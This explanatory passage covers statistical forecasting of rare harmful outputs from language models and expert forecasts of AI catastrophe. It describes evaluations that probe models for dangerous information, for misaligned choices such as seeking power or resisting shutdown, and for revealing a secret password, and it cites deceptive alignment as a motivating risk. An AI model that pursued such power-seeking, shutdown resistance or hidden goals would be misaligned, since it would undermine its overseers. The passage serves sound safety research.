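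The fault histories are also under review in a four-year project funded by a Nevada state agency and described in *Assessment of Legacy Fault Studies and New Geological Mapping* (Koehler and Faulds, 2025). The paper reports large uncertainties in the dates of past earthquakes and the rates at which the faults slip. New dates could change how often analysts expect earthquakes, but they would not remove the conflict between the 1998 curve and the surviving rocks. That conflict comes from comparing the curve's overall prediction with what is still standing, regardless of which mixture of earthquakes produced the prediction.

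Survival alone can't test an annual chance of 1 in 100 million, because the surviving object would need to have been fragile for about 300 million years. The cavities can test annual chances down to about 1 in 4 million, and beyond that the argument depends on the strength of rock. A heavy tail is as much an assumption as a thin one, though it is often treated as the cautious choice. It implies that strong shaking should already have happened a certain number of times, so analysts can work out what that shaking would have broken and check whether it is still intact.

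## Forecasting rare harmful answers from language models

Before releasing a language model (an AI system that writes answers to typed requests, or prompts), a company usually tests it on hundreds or thousands of prompts. After release, people may send it billions a day. If none of 1,000 test prompts gets a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 3 in 1,000. Even at a rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion prompts a day would give 1,000 harmful answers a day.

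In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat forecasting rare harmful answers as an extreme value problem. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test to the most dangerous one in a much larger set, as a hydrologist extrapolates from annual peaks to the 1,000-year flood. Most of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. But the larger set always came from the same source as the test, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with real users.

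### Elicitation probabilities

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing each request once can miss many of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. The study gave five small models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, answered 1.6% of them harmfully when sampled once per request, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. A test in which every answer was harmless therefore still contains information, because some prompts came closer to a harmful answer than others.

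Let Q(n) be the threshold that the elicitation probability of one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. It is the counterpart of the n-year flood. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the worst of n prompts exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so Q(n) is not an upper bound.

To extrapolate Q(n), Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

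$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, and 50% has a score of 0.37. As p approaches 1, the score grows without limit, so any extrapolated score converts back into a valid probability.

They then take the ten highest scores in a test of m prompts and give the i-th highest an exceedance probability of i/m. Next they fit a straight line to the logarithm of these probabilities, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ:

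$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope a is negative. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast (Jones and colleagues print this formula with the wrong sign on b):

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = \exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right)$$

A straight line here means the tail falls exponentially as the score rises. This is the tail of a Gumbel distribution, which is the GEV with its shape fixed at zero, so Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. The tail is thin only on the score's scale. In terms of the elicitation probability, −ln Q(n) shrinks as a power of n, and the line's slope determines how fast.

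They chose the Gumbel by analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used to train it, and drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is a little like using more computation. They also cite the limit theorem for maxima, but that theorem allows any value of the shape parameter, not only the Gumbel's.

### From 1,000 prompts to 100,000

Suppose the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 prompts lie exactly on a line, and the elicitation probability is 1 in 100,000 for the tenth-highest prompt and 1 in 1,000 for the highest. The slope is then about −4.5 and b is about −15.6. The two probabilities are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.6.

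| Number of prompts n | Exponent | Forecast Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.08 | 8.3% |
| 1 million | −0.65 | 22% |

A developer who saw no harmful answers in the test would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce one about once in 12 tries.

The forecast depends heavily on very few prompts. If the highest elicitation probability were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 8% to 43%. Even if the original line were exactly right, about 15% of tests of this size would by chance contain a prompt that dangerous.

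### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Another language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic, and the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. The second was choosing a misaligned action, such as gaining power or resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. For this, they tested a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and varied the background instructions that set its role, again about 100,000 times.

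They split the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest extrapolation was 900-fold. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Normal distribution |
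|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Dangerous information: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one such answer | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

In the first row, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error of 1.67 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. The average error of the Gumbel-tail forecasts fell from about 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while forecasts from the normal distribution barely improved. The small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive than they look, because the highest probabilities there were already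 large.

The normal distribution is an easy baseline to beat because its tail is thinner than the Gumbel's on the score's scale and its fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts. It underestimated the highest elicitation probability for dangerous information 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. A model that estimates the shape parameter from the data would be a harder comparison, since fixing that parameter at zero made the rainfall estimates at Maiquetía wrong. Jones and colleagues leave testing other extreme value distributions to later work.

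Most of these figures also concern the probability of one exact sentence, which a model's developer can compute without drawing any answers. But a harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later prompt would be worse than the worst one in the test. When no test prompt had reached a probability of 50% but a later one did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

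### Is the line straight?

Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum analysed the estimator independently and found that its forecasts are usually too high, even when the tail is exactly straight. With ten points and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast matches the worst prompt in a deployment about 4.6 times that size. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' own results, in which overestimates, the safer kind of error, were more common than underestimates.

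A curved tail that falls faster than exponentially on the score's scale makes the forecast even higher, while a heavier one can make it too low. To see which shapes occur in practice, Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They scored a small model's behaviour on these prompts in five ways, including the length and toxicity of answers, and extrapolated from 5,000 prompts to 50,000. The forecasts were too high on average for four of the scores and too low for the fifth. Three of those four scores seemed to have an upper limit, which a straight-line extrapolation doesn't account for. The scores are only loosely related to serious harm, but the results don't support using one tail shape for every behaviour.

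Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the method's reliance on ten points is a weakness, and their results suggest roughly how much it matters. When they averaged the forecasts from many random test sets, the error for the share of dangerous-information prompts above a threshold fell from 0.80 to 0.38. A developer with a single test set can't average forecasts this way, and the published method gives no margin of error.

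### A kind of prompt missing from the test

A straight line through ordinary prompts is no help if the worst answers come from a different kind of prompt. Suppose a fraction ε of all prompts belongs to a much more dangerous kind. The chance that a test of m prompts contains none of them, while a deployment of N prompts contains at least one, is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right]$$

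If one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none, and a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly contain about ten. The prompts are a mixed population, like the winter and summer floods on the Ahr. Estimating the shape parameter from a test that missed the rare prompts wouldn't help, because the data contain nothing from the second population.

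Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reach the extreme tail, but did not test this failure separately. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately created it. They told a small model to keep a password secret and mixed a few unusually effective prompts into a large number of weaker ones. In one illustrative run, the line predicted that the worst of about 2,000 prompts would have a 35% chance of revealing the password, and the true figure was 93%. They chose the proportions so that the test set would usually miss the effective prompts, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

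Schwarzer and Niekum also tried retraining models to make the tail straighter. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only by about 1.4 in three runs with an 8-billion-parameter model. A tail can become easier to forecast without becoming smaller. An early version of the training often made the models more predictable by making them more dangerous, and they had to block changes of that kind.

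### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Extrapolating across prompts requires an elicitation probability for each one, and estimating small probabilities by plain sampling takes many answers. With 100 answers per prompt, a researcher can't tell a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100 million. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They sampled from a less safe variant of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. They could then estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

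Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, instead measured how often harmful answers occurred in several mixtures of a model and a less safe variant, then extrapolated to the original model. On one small model, they could distinguish prompts that never produced a harmful answer in 100,000 tries from those that occasionally did, using up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling. Their method also assumes a straight-line trend, and they warn that this may not hold in other settings.

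A more ambitious idea is to calculate the probability of a harmful answer from the model's internal workings, without finding a prompt that triggers it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, wants such estimates as a possible defence against worst-case behaviour. One example in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing while pursuing other goals.

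Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC started with a much simpler problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular token when the input came from a precisely defined random source of text. They compared importance sampling over inputs, which searches for texts that trigger the token and corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces, with a method that fits a distribution to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and calculates the probability from that. Importance sampling did best in their tests.

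*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined both approaches on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no text that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. ARC's activation method splits each observed activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 1,000 observations into a million artificial ones. This pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent. The method makes them uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and here that dependence mostly led to overestimates.

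Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. With rising levels L₁ to L_K, where L_K is the level at which the event occurs and L₀ is below every possible score s, the probability is

$$P(s \ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k \mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

Nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a combined probability of one in a billion, and each stage is common enough to sample. This staged method was usually less biased than ARC's, but ARC's could still score better if underestimates counted as much worse than overestimates. The staged method also samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so it still relies on an assumption about the tail. All of this work concerns single tokens from tiny models. A harmful answer contains hundreds of tokens, and someone has to judge whether it is harmful.

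### Real users

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They note that this could fail if people adapt their prompts to the model or start using it for new purposes, but they did not study either case. They suggest taking test prompts from past use or from a small trial release, although neither would capture later changes in prompts.

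Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, in one case from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They then used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first and contained rewordings of the same requests.

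Pernice and Aranguri raise a related objection to Jones and colleagues' results. The regular growth of the highest elicitation probabilities may depend more on how the prompts in a particular collection vary than on the model. If so, the same model could have a quite different tail with another collection. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, which estimates how often 12 models produce extremely long answers and how often ten of those models produce extremely repetitive ones. The probabilities varied substantially with the artificial source of the prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

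Another problem is that prompts from people searching for failures are not independent random draws. In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 prompts has an 8% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the forecast counts it once. If someone finds that prompt and shares it, and 1,000 people try it, they will get about 80 harmful answers. The danger then depends on how people react to one another, as it did with the stock funds in August 2007.

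*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of forecast, which OpenAI has compared with what happened after release. The researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time.

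A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant bias, since forecasts that were all ten times too low would still correlate perfectly with the actual rates. Comparison with simpler forecasts is more informative. In 8 of the 11 categories where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method beat the assumption that the old rate would continue. It did so in only 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed by less.

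Replaying conversations largely solves the problem of unrepresentative prompts, at least until people change how they use the model. But according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), it can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily. To estimate anything rarer, OpenAI would have to extrapolate, and Jones and colleagues have tested their extrapolation method only on prompts written by a language model.

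## Expert forecasts of an AI catastrophe

In 2022, 88 people with good records in forecasting contests gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3%. Neither group could extrapolate from milder cases, as Jones and colleagues did from their test prompts, because no comparable series of events exists. Both groups had to estimate the tail from their own judgement, and combining their answers into one number adds another assumption about the tail.

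### The 2022 tournament

The figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which 169 people joined between June and October 2022. The results appeared in July 2023 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The organisers recruited experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks, and superforecasters, who had proved unusually accurate on short-range questions. Participants first made forecasts in private, then argued in teams and revised their answers. They could win money for explanations their teammates found useful.

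A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of all humans within five years. Extinction meant that AI reduced the human population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
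| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Participants who gave low estimates of extinction risk argued mainly that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places. Those who gave high estimates replied that there were many possible ways to do it and that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

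Four months of debate changed few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and notes that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for dates too distant for anyone to prove them wrong soon. Karger, the institute's research director, offers a more charitable explanation in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). An exponential curve looks almost flat near its start, so people who disagree about 2100 could reasonably agree about 2024. The tournament's results don't show which explanation is right.

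The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring them closer. The groups had started about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to the best question to close the gap by only about one point. Much of their disagreement was about when the danger would come, since over the next 1,000 years the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%.

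### Forecasts that have come due

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
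| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, their combined probability would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But faster progress in language models was behind all four, so they count as little more than one surprise. Across all fields, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple prediction of no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

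The mistake about AI progress gives some reason to think the superforecasters' risk estimates were too low. After the tournament, the organisers asked what the risk would be if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. AI experts gave 6% on the same assumption, so the groups disagreed about more than the speed of progress.

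The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate in the short term held a particular view of the long-term risks, but the correlations were all close to zero.

### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel, described in its *Introducing LEAP*, that answers new questions every few weeks or months. In a survey of the panel in May and June 2026, the institute asked about AI catastrophe again, with the same 10% threshold but separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these medians for the experts.

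| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional forecasts from a different panel, so comparing them with the 2022 figures can't show whether experts have become more or less worried.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, so the superforecasters were more pessimistic here.

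Together, the answers imply a very heavy tail. Ten percent of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50, yet the experts' probability falls only from 62% to between 1% and 5%. If a single power law connected the two, an event with ten times as many deaths would be less than twice as rare. In Mandelbrot's cotton prices, a tenfold larger change was about 50 times rarer. The forecasters were probably thinking of two kinds of event: cyberattacks and errors in infrastructure for the smaller death toll, and something like a loss of control for the larger. If so, the number of small accidents will be of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

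A second 2026 survey used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, and its results seem far more alarming. It counted any of three outcomes as catastrophic: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With feasible precautions, that number fell to 5.

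The combined probability depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all depended on the same few causes, it could be close to 10%, as with the layers of mortgage pools. The institute's panel gave about a 15% chance of its smaller disaster by 2031. The surveys are compatible if the experts in the second one saw the 18 risks as closely linked; otherwise, their estimates conflict sharply.

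### Ten forecasts, three answers

Suppose nine forecasters put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 2.1%, about 21 times as high. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the forecasts, is 0.17%. For n forecasts p₁ to pₙ, the two means are

$$\bar p_{\text{arith}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad \bar p_{\text{geom}}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

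Small changes to the panel show what each method depends on.

| Ten forecasts | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 20% | 0.1% | 0.17% | 2.1% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 90% | 0.1% | 0.20% | 9.1% |
| Eight at 0.1%, one at 20%, one at 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| Six at 0.1%, four at 20% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Four at 0.1%, six at 20% | 20% | 2.4% | 12% |

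The highest forecasts largely determine the arithmetic mean, much as the heaviest-tailed distributions dominated the average for Maiquetía. One extremely low forecast can drag down the geometric mean, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero. The median does not depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are, but it can jump 200-fold when the group on the other side of it gains two people.

The right way to combine the forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them has the correct picture of the world and we can't tell which, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. It is also the right average for calculating expected losses. If they all have the same evidence and one outlier misjudged it, the median or the geometric mean is better. The tournament's organisers reported medians, and taking the median improved accuracy on the resolved questions by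 about one standard deviation. But those were mostly ordinary questions, on which an outlying forecast is more likely to be a mistake.

The method used to pool forecasts matters a lot here because experts disagree so much. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If a panel had equal numbers from the institute's concerned and sceptical groups, and each member gave their group's figure, the arithmetic mean would be about 10% and the geometric mean about 1.5%. Adding one more sceptic would bring the median down to the sceptics' figure of 0.12%.

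The choice of whom to recruit therefore affects the combined forecast, as the choice of pooling rule does. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement report that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. They add that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Nobody knows what the median would have been among AI experts in general.

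### What a good record can show

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. The scores differ by only about 0.0001, although the second forecast is ten times as high. Changing a forecast from 40% to 30% on an ordinary question that resolves "no" improves the score by 0.07, some 700 times as much.

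Suppose the true chance is 1% on each of many independent questions. The forecaster who says 1% will score better in the long run, but the expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 2,000 questions. Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is a single question, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% events gets an average score of about 0.125. Lower is better, so this forecaster loses to one who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the 50% ones, and who scores about 0.1. A leaderboard can therefore rank people almost entirely by skills unrelated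 to predicting tail events. The backtest of Value at Risk had a similar weakness, since a bank could pass it with a badly wrong model of its worst days.

The inventors of superforecasting largely accept that it is a poor guide to extreme events. When Nassim Taleb and others attacked it on those grounds, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that it was never meant to predict such events. Philip Tetlock, who led the early research, designed it to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that forecasters who are well calibrated on such questions are not necessarily well calibrated on long-range ones.

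The tournament used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what the other participants will say, because outcomes for 2050 or 2100 come too late to reward anyone. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. These results would support low estimates if people who predict their colleagues well also predict the world well. Hadshar is cautious about this inference because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another better, and many of them know each other. Reciprocal scoring also rewards forecasters for agreeing with their group when the whole group is wrong about the tail.

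### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question about a small probability can affect the answer more than what the forecaster knows. In a companion survey to the tournament, members of the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. When the same people answered again after seeing a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, the medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, respectively.

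For AI, this is a factor of 600,000. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people had picked the lowest number on the list, then chose a higher one when the researchers removed the lowest entries. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. In another example from Karger, the head of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as an optimist about AI extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

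Karger and colleagues had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters when the interview appeared in 2024. Those groups' answers would probably change less than the public's, because many experts already had a considered view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would still change an estimate by a factor of 600. Researchers could measure this well before 2100. Karger suggests asking for small but known probabilities, such as the chance of being killed by lightning, and seeing which form of question gives the most accurate answers.

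### When the argument itself is wrong

Someone who calculates that a risk is one in a million has an argument for that figure, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, calculate the total risk R by weighing the two possibilities:

$$R=(1-f)\,r+f\,s$$

Here r is the argument's estimate of the risk, f is the chance that the argument is flawed, and s is the risk of catastrophe if it is. If r is one in a million and f and s are both 1%, the total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. Only about 1% of that comes from the original estimate.

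To gauge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They divide failures into those of theory, model and calculation. The physicist Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the Earth's age because nobody yet knew of radioactive heating, a failure of theory. American weapon designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction. An argument with 30 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

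Nobody should accept an extremely small probability at face value. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. The paper treats this as a case where doubt about the estimate far outweighs the estimate itself.

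The weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed. With the other two numbers unchanged, it decides the result almost alone.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

Ord and colleagues admit that the hardest term to estimate is the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, and that we have very little idea what it is for the collider. They calculate that if the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, this risk would have to be below 0.15%. They think it is too bold to assume that without further argument. But a critic could equally ask for an argument that the risk is above 0.15%, and Ord and colleagues don't give one.

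A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. An earlier American collider ran for five years on the basis of a safety analysis that had overlooked a subtle bias. If accelerators or cosmic rays could destroy planets, only people on planets that had survived could study the question. The analysis had put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Two researchers later corrected the flaw and put the risk below 1 in a trillion.

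The missing number is in effect the risk we would assign if we had never seen the argument. An analyst can estimate it for a flood by looking at other rivers, but AI has no such set of comparable cases, so the analyst has to rely on expert judgement. The formula's result is then just a more orderly version of what the experts already thought.

Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong works better as a check on an expert forecast than as a correction to it. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million. If they accepted at least a 1% chance that they had seriously misunderstood AI, their median implies that the risk in that case was at most 1 in 10,000. A good forecaster has already allowed for being wrong, so simply adding a correction would count the same doubt twice. The correction applies more directly to calculated figures, including those from AI risk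 models that multiply the probabilities of separate steps.

*Probing the Improbable* answers the objection that the formula makes everything look dangerous because no argument is ever certain. It notes that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The paper also shows that independent arguments reduce the problem. If three arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. Experts' forecasts are rarely that independent. Karger recalls tournament participants who based their numbers on a single book by Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-author of the paper.

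### Too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. They say AI forecasters have no suitable set of past cases or established theory, and must rely on subjective judgement. They add that nobody can measure how well forecasters predict events this rare. They also suspect the published estimates are too high, and recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk levels, including a negligible one.

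They are largely right about measurement. Forecasters' short-term accuracy has shown no relation to their views about long-term risks, the Brier score can barely distinguish a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%, and rewording a question changed the public's estimates by a factor of 600,000. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests were a poor fit for existential risk.

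A common reply is that governments have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch without large trials to draw on. When doing nothing is also a choice, people must work with rough probabilities from experts. Karger adds that politicians who debate these risks already assume the risks are large enough to matter, and that others can at least disagree with a published number.

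This means a government can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't make any particular median trustworthy. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a measure that reduces its probability by one hundredth of its current value saves 80,000 lives on average when the risk is 1%, and 6,400 when it is 0.08%, the panel's two figures for 2030. Many costly measures would be worthwhile in both cases. If the risk is 1 in 30 million, the same measure saves about a quarter of one life. So the disagreement between the panel's scenarios may not matter much to a government, but Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about the order of magnitude does.

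The evidence that the estimates are too high is mixed. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend months in a tournament about it, and people asked for a percentage seldom think of numbers far below 1%. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 also fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, although Karger warns against reading much into that. But the forecasters underestimated AI progress, and those with the lowest risk estimates underestimated it most. Even if recruitment and wording explain the high estimates, that wouldn't show that the true risk is low.

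According to Tetlock and colleagues, superforecasters try to predict as many events as possible with few false alarms, while Taleb would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a disaster that threatens the whole system. Better estimates would not remove this difference in aims, because a government can adopt either policy given the same probabilities.

The tournament's participants disagreed more about the risk than about what to do. The organisers asked them before and after the debate how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers. Both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share each time.

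## AI risk models that multiply the probabilities of separate steps

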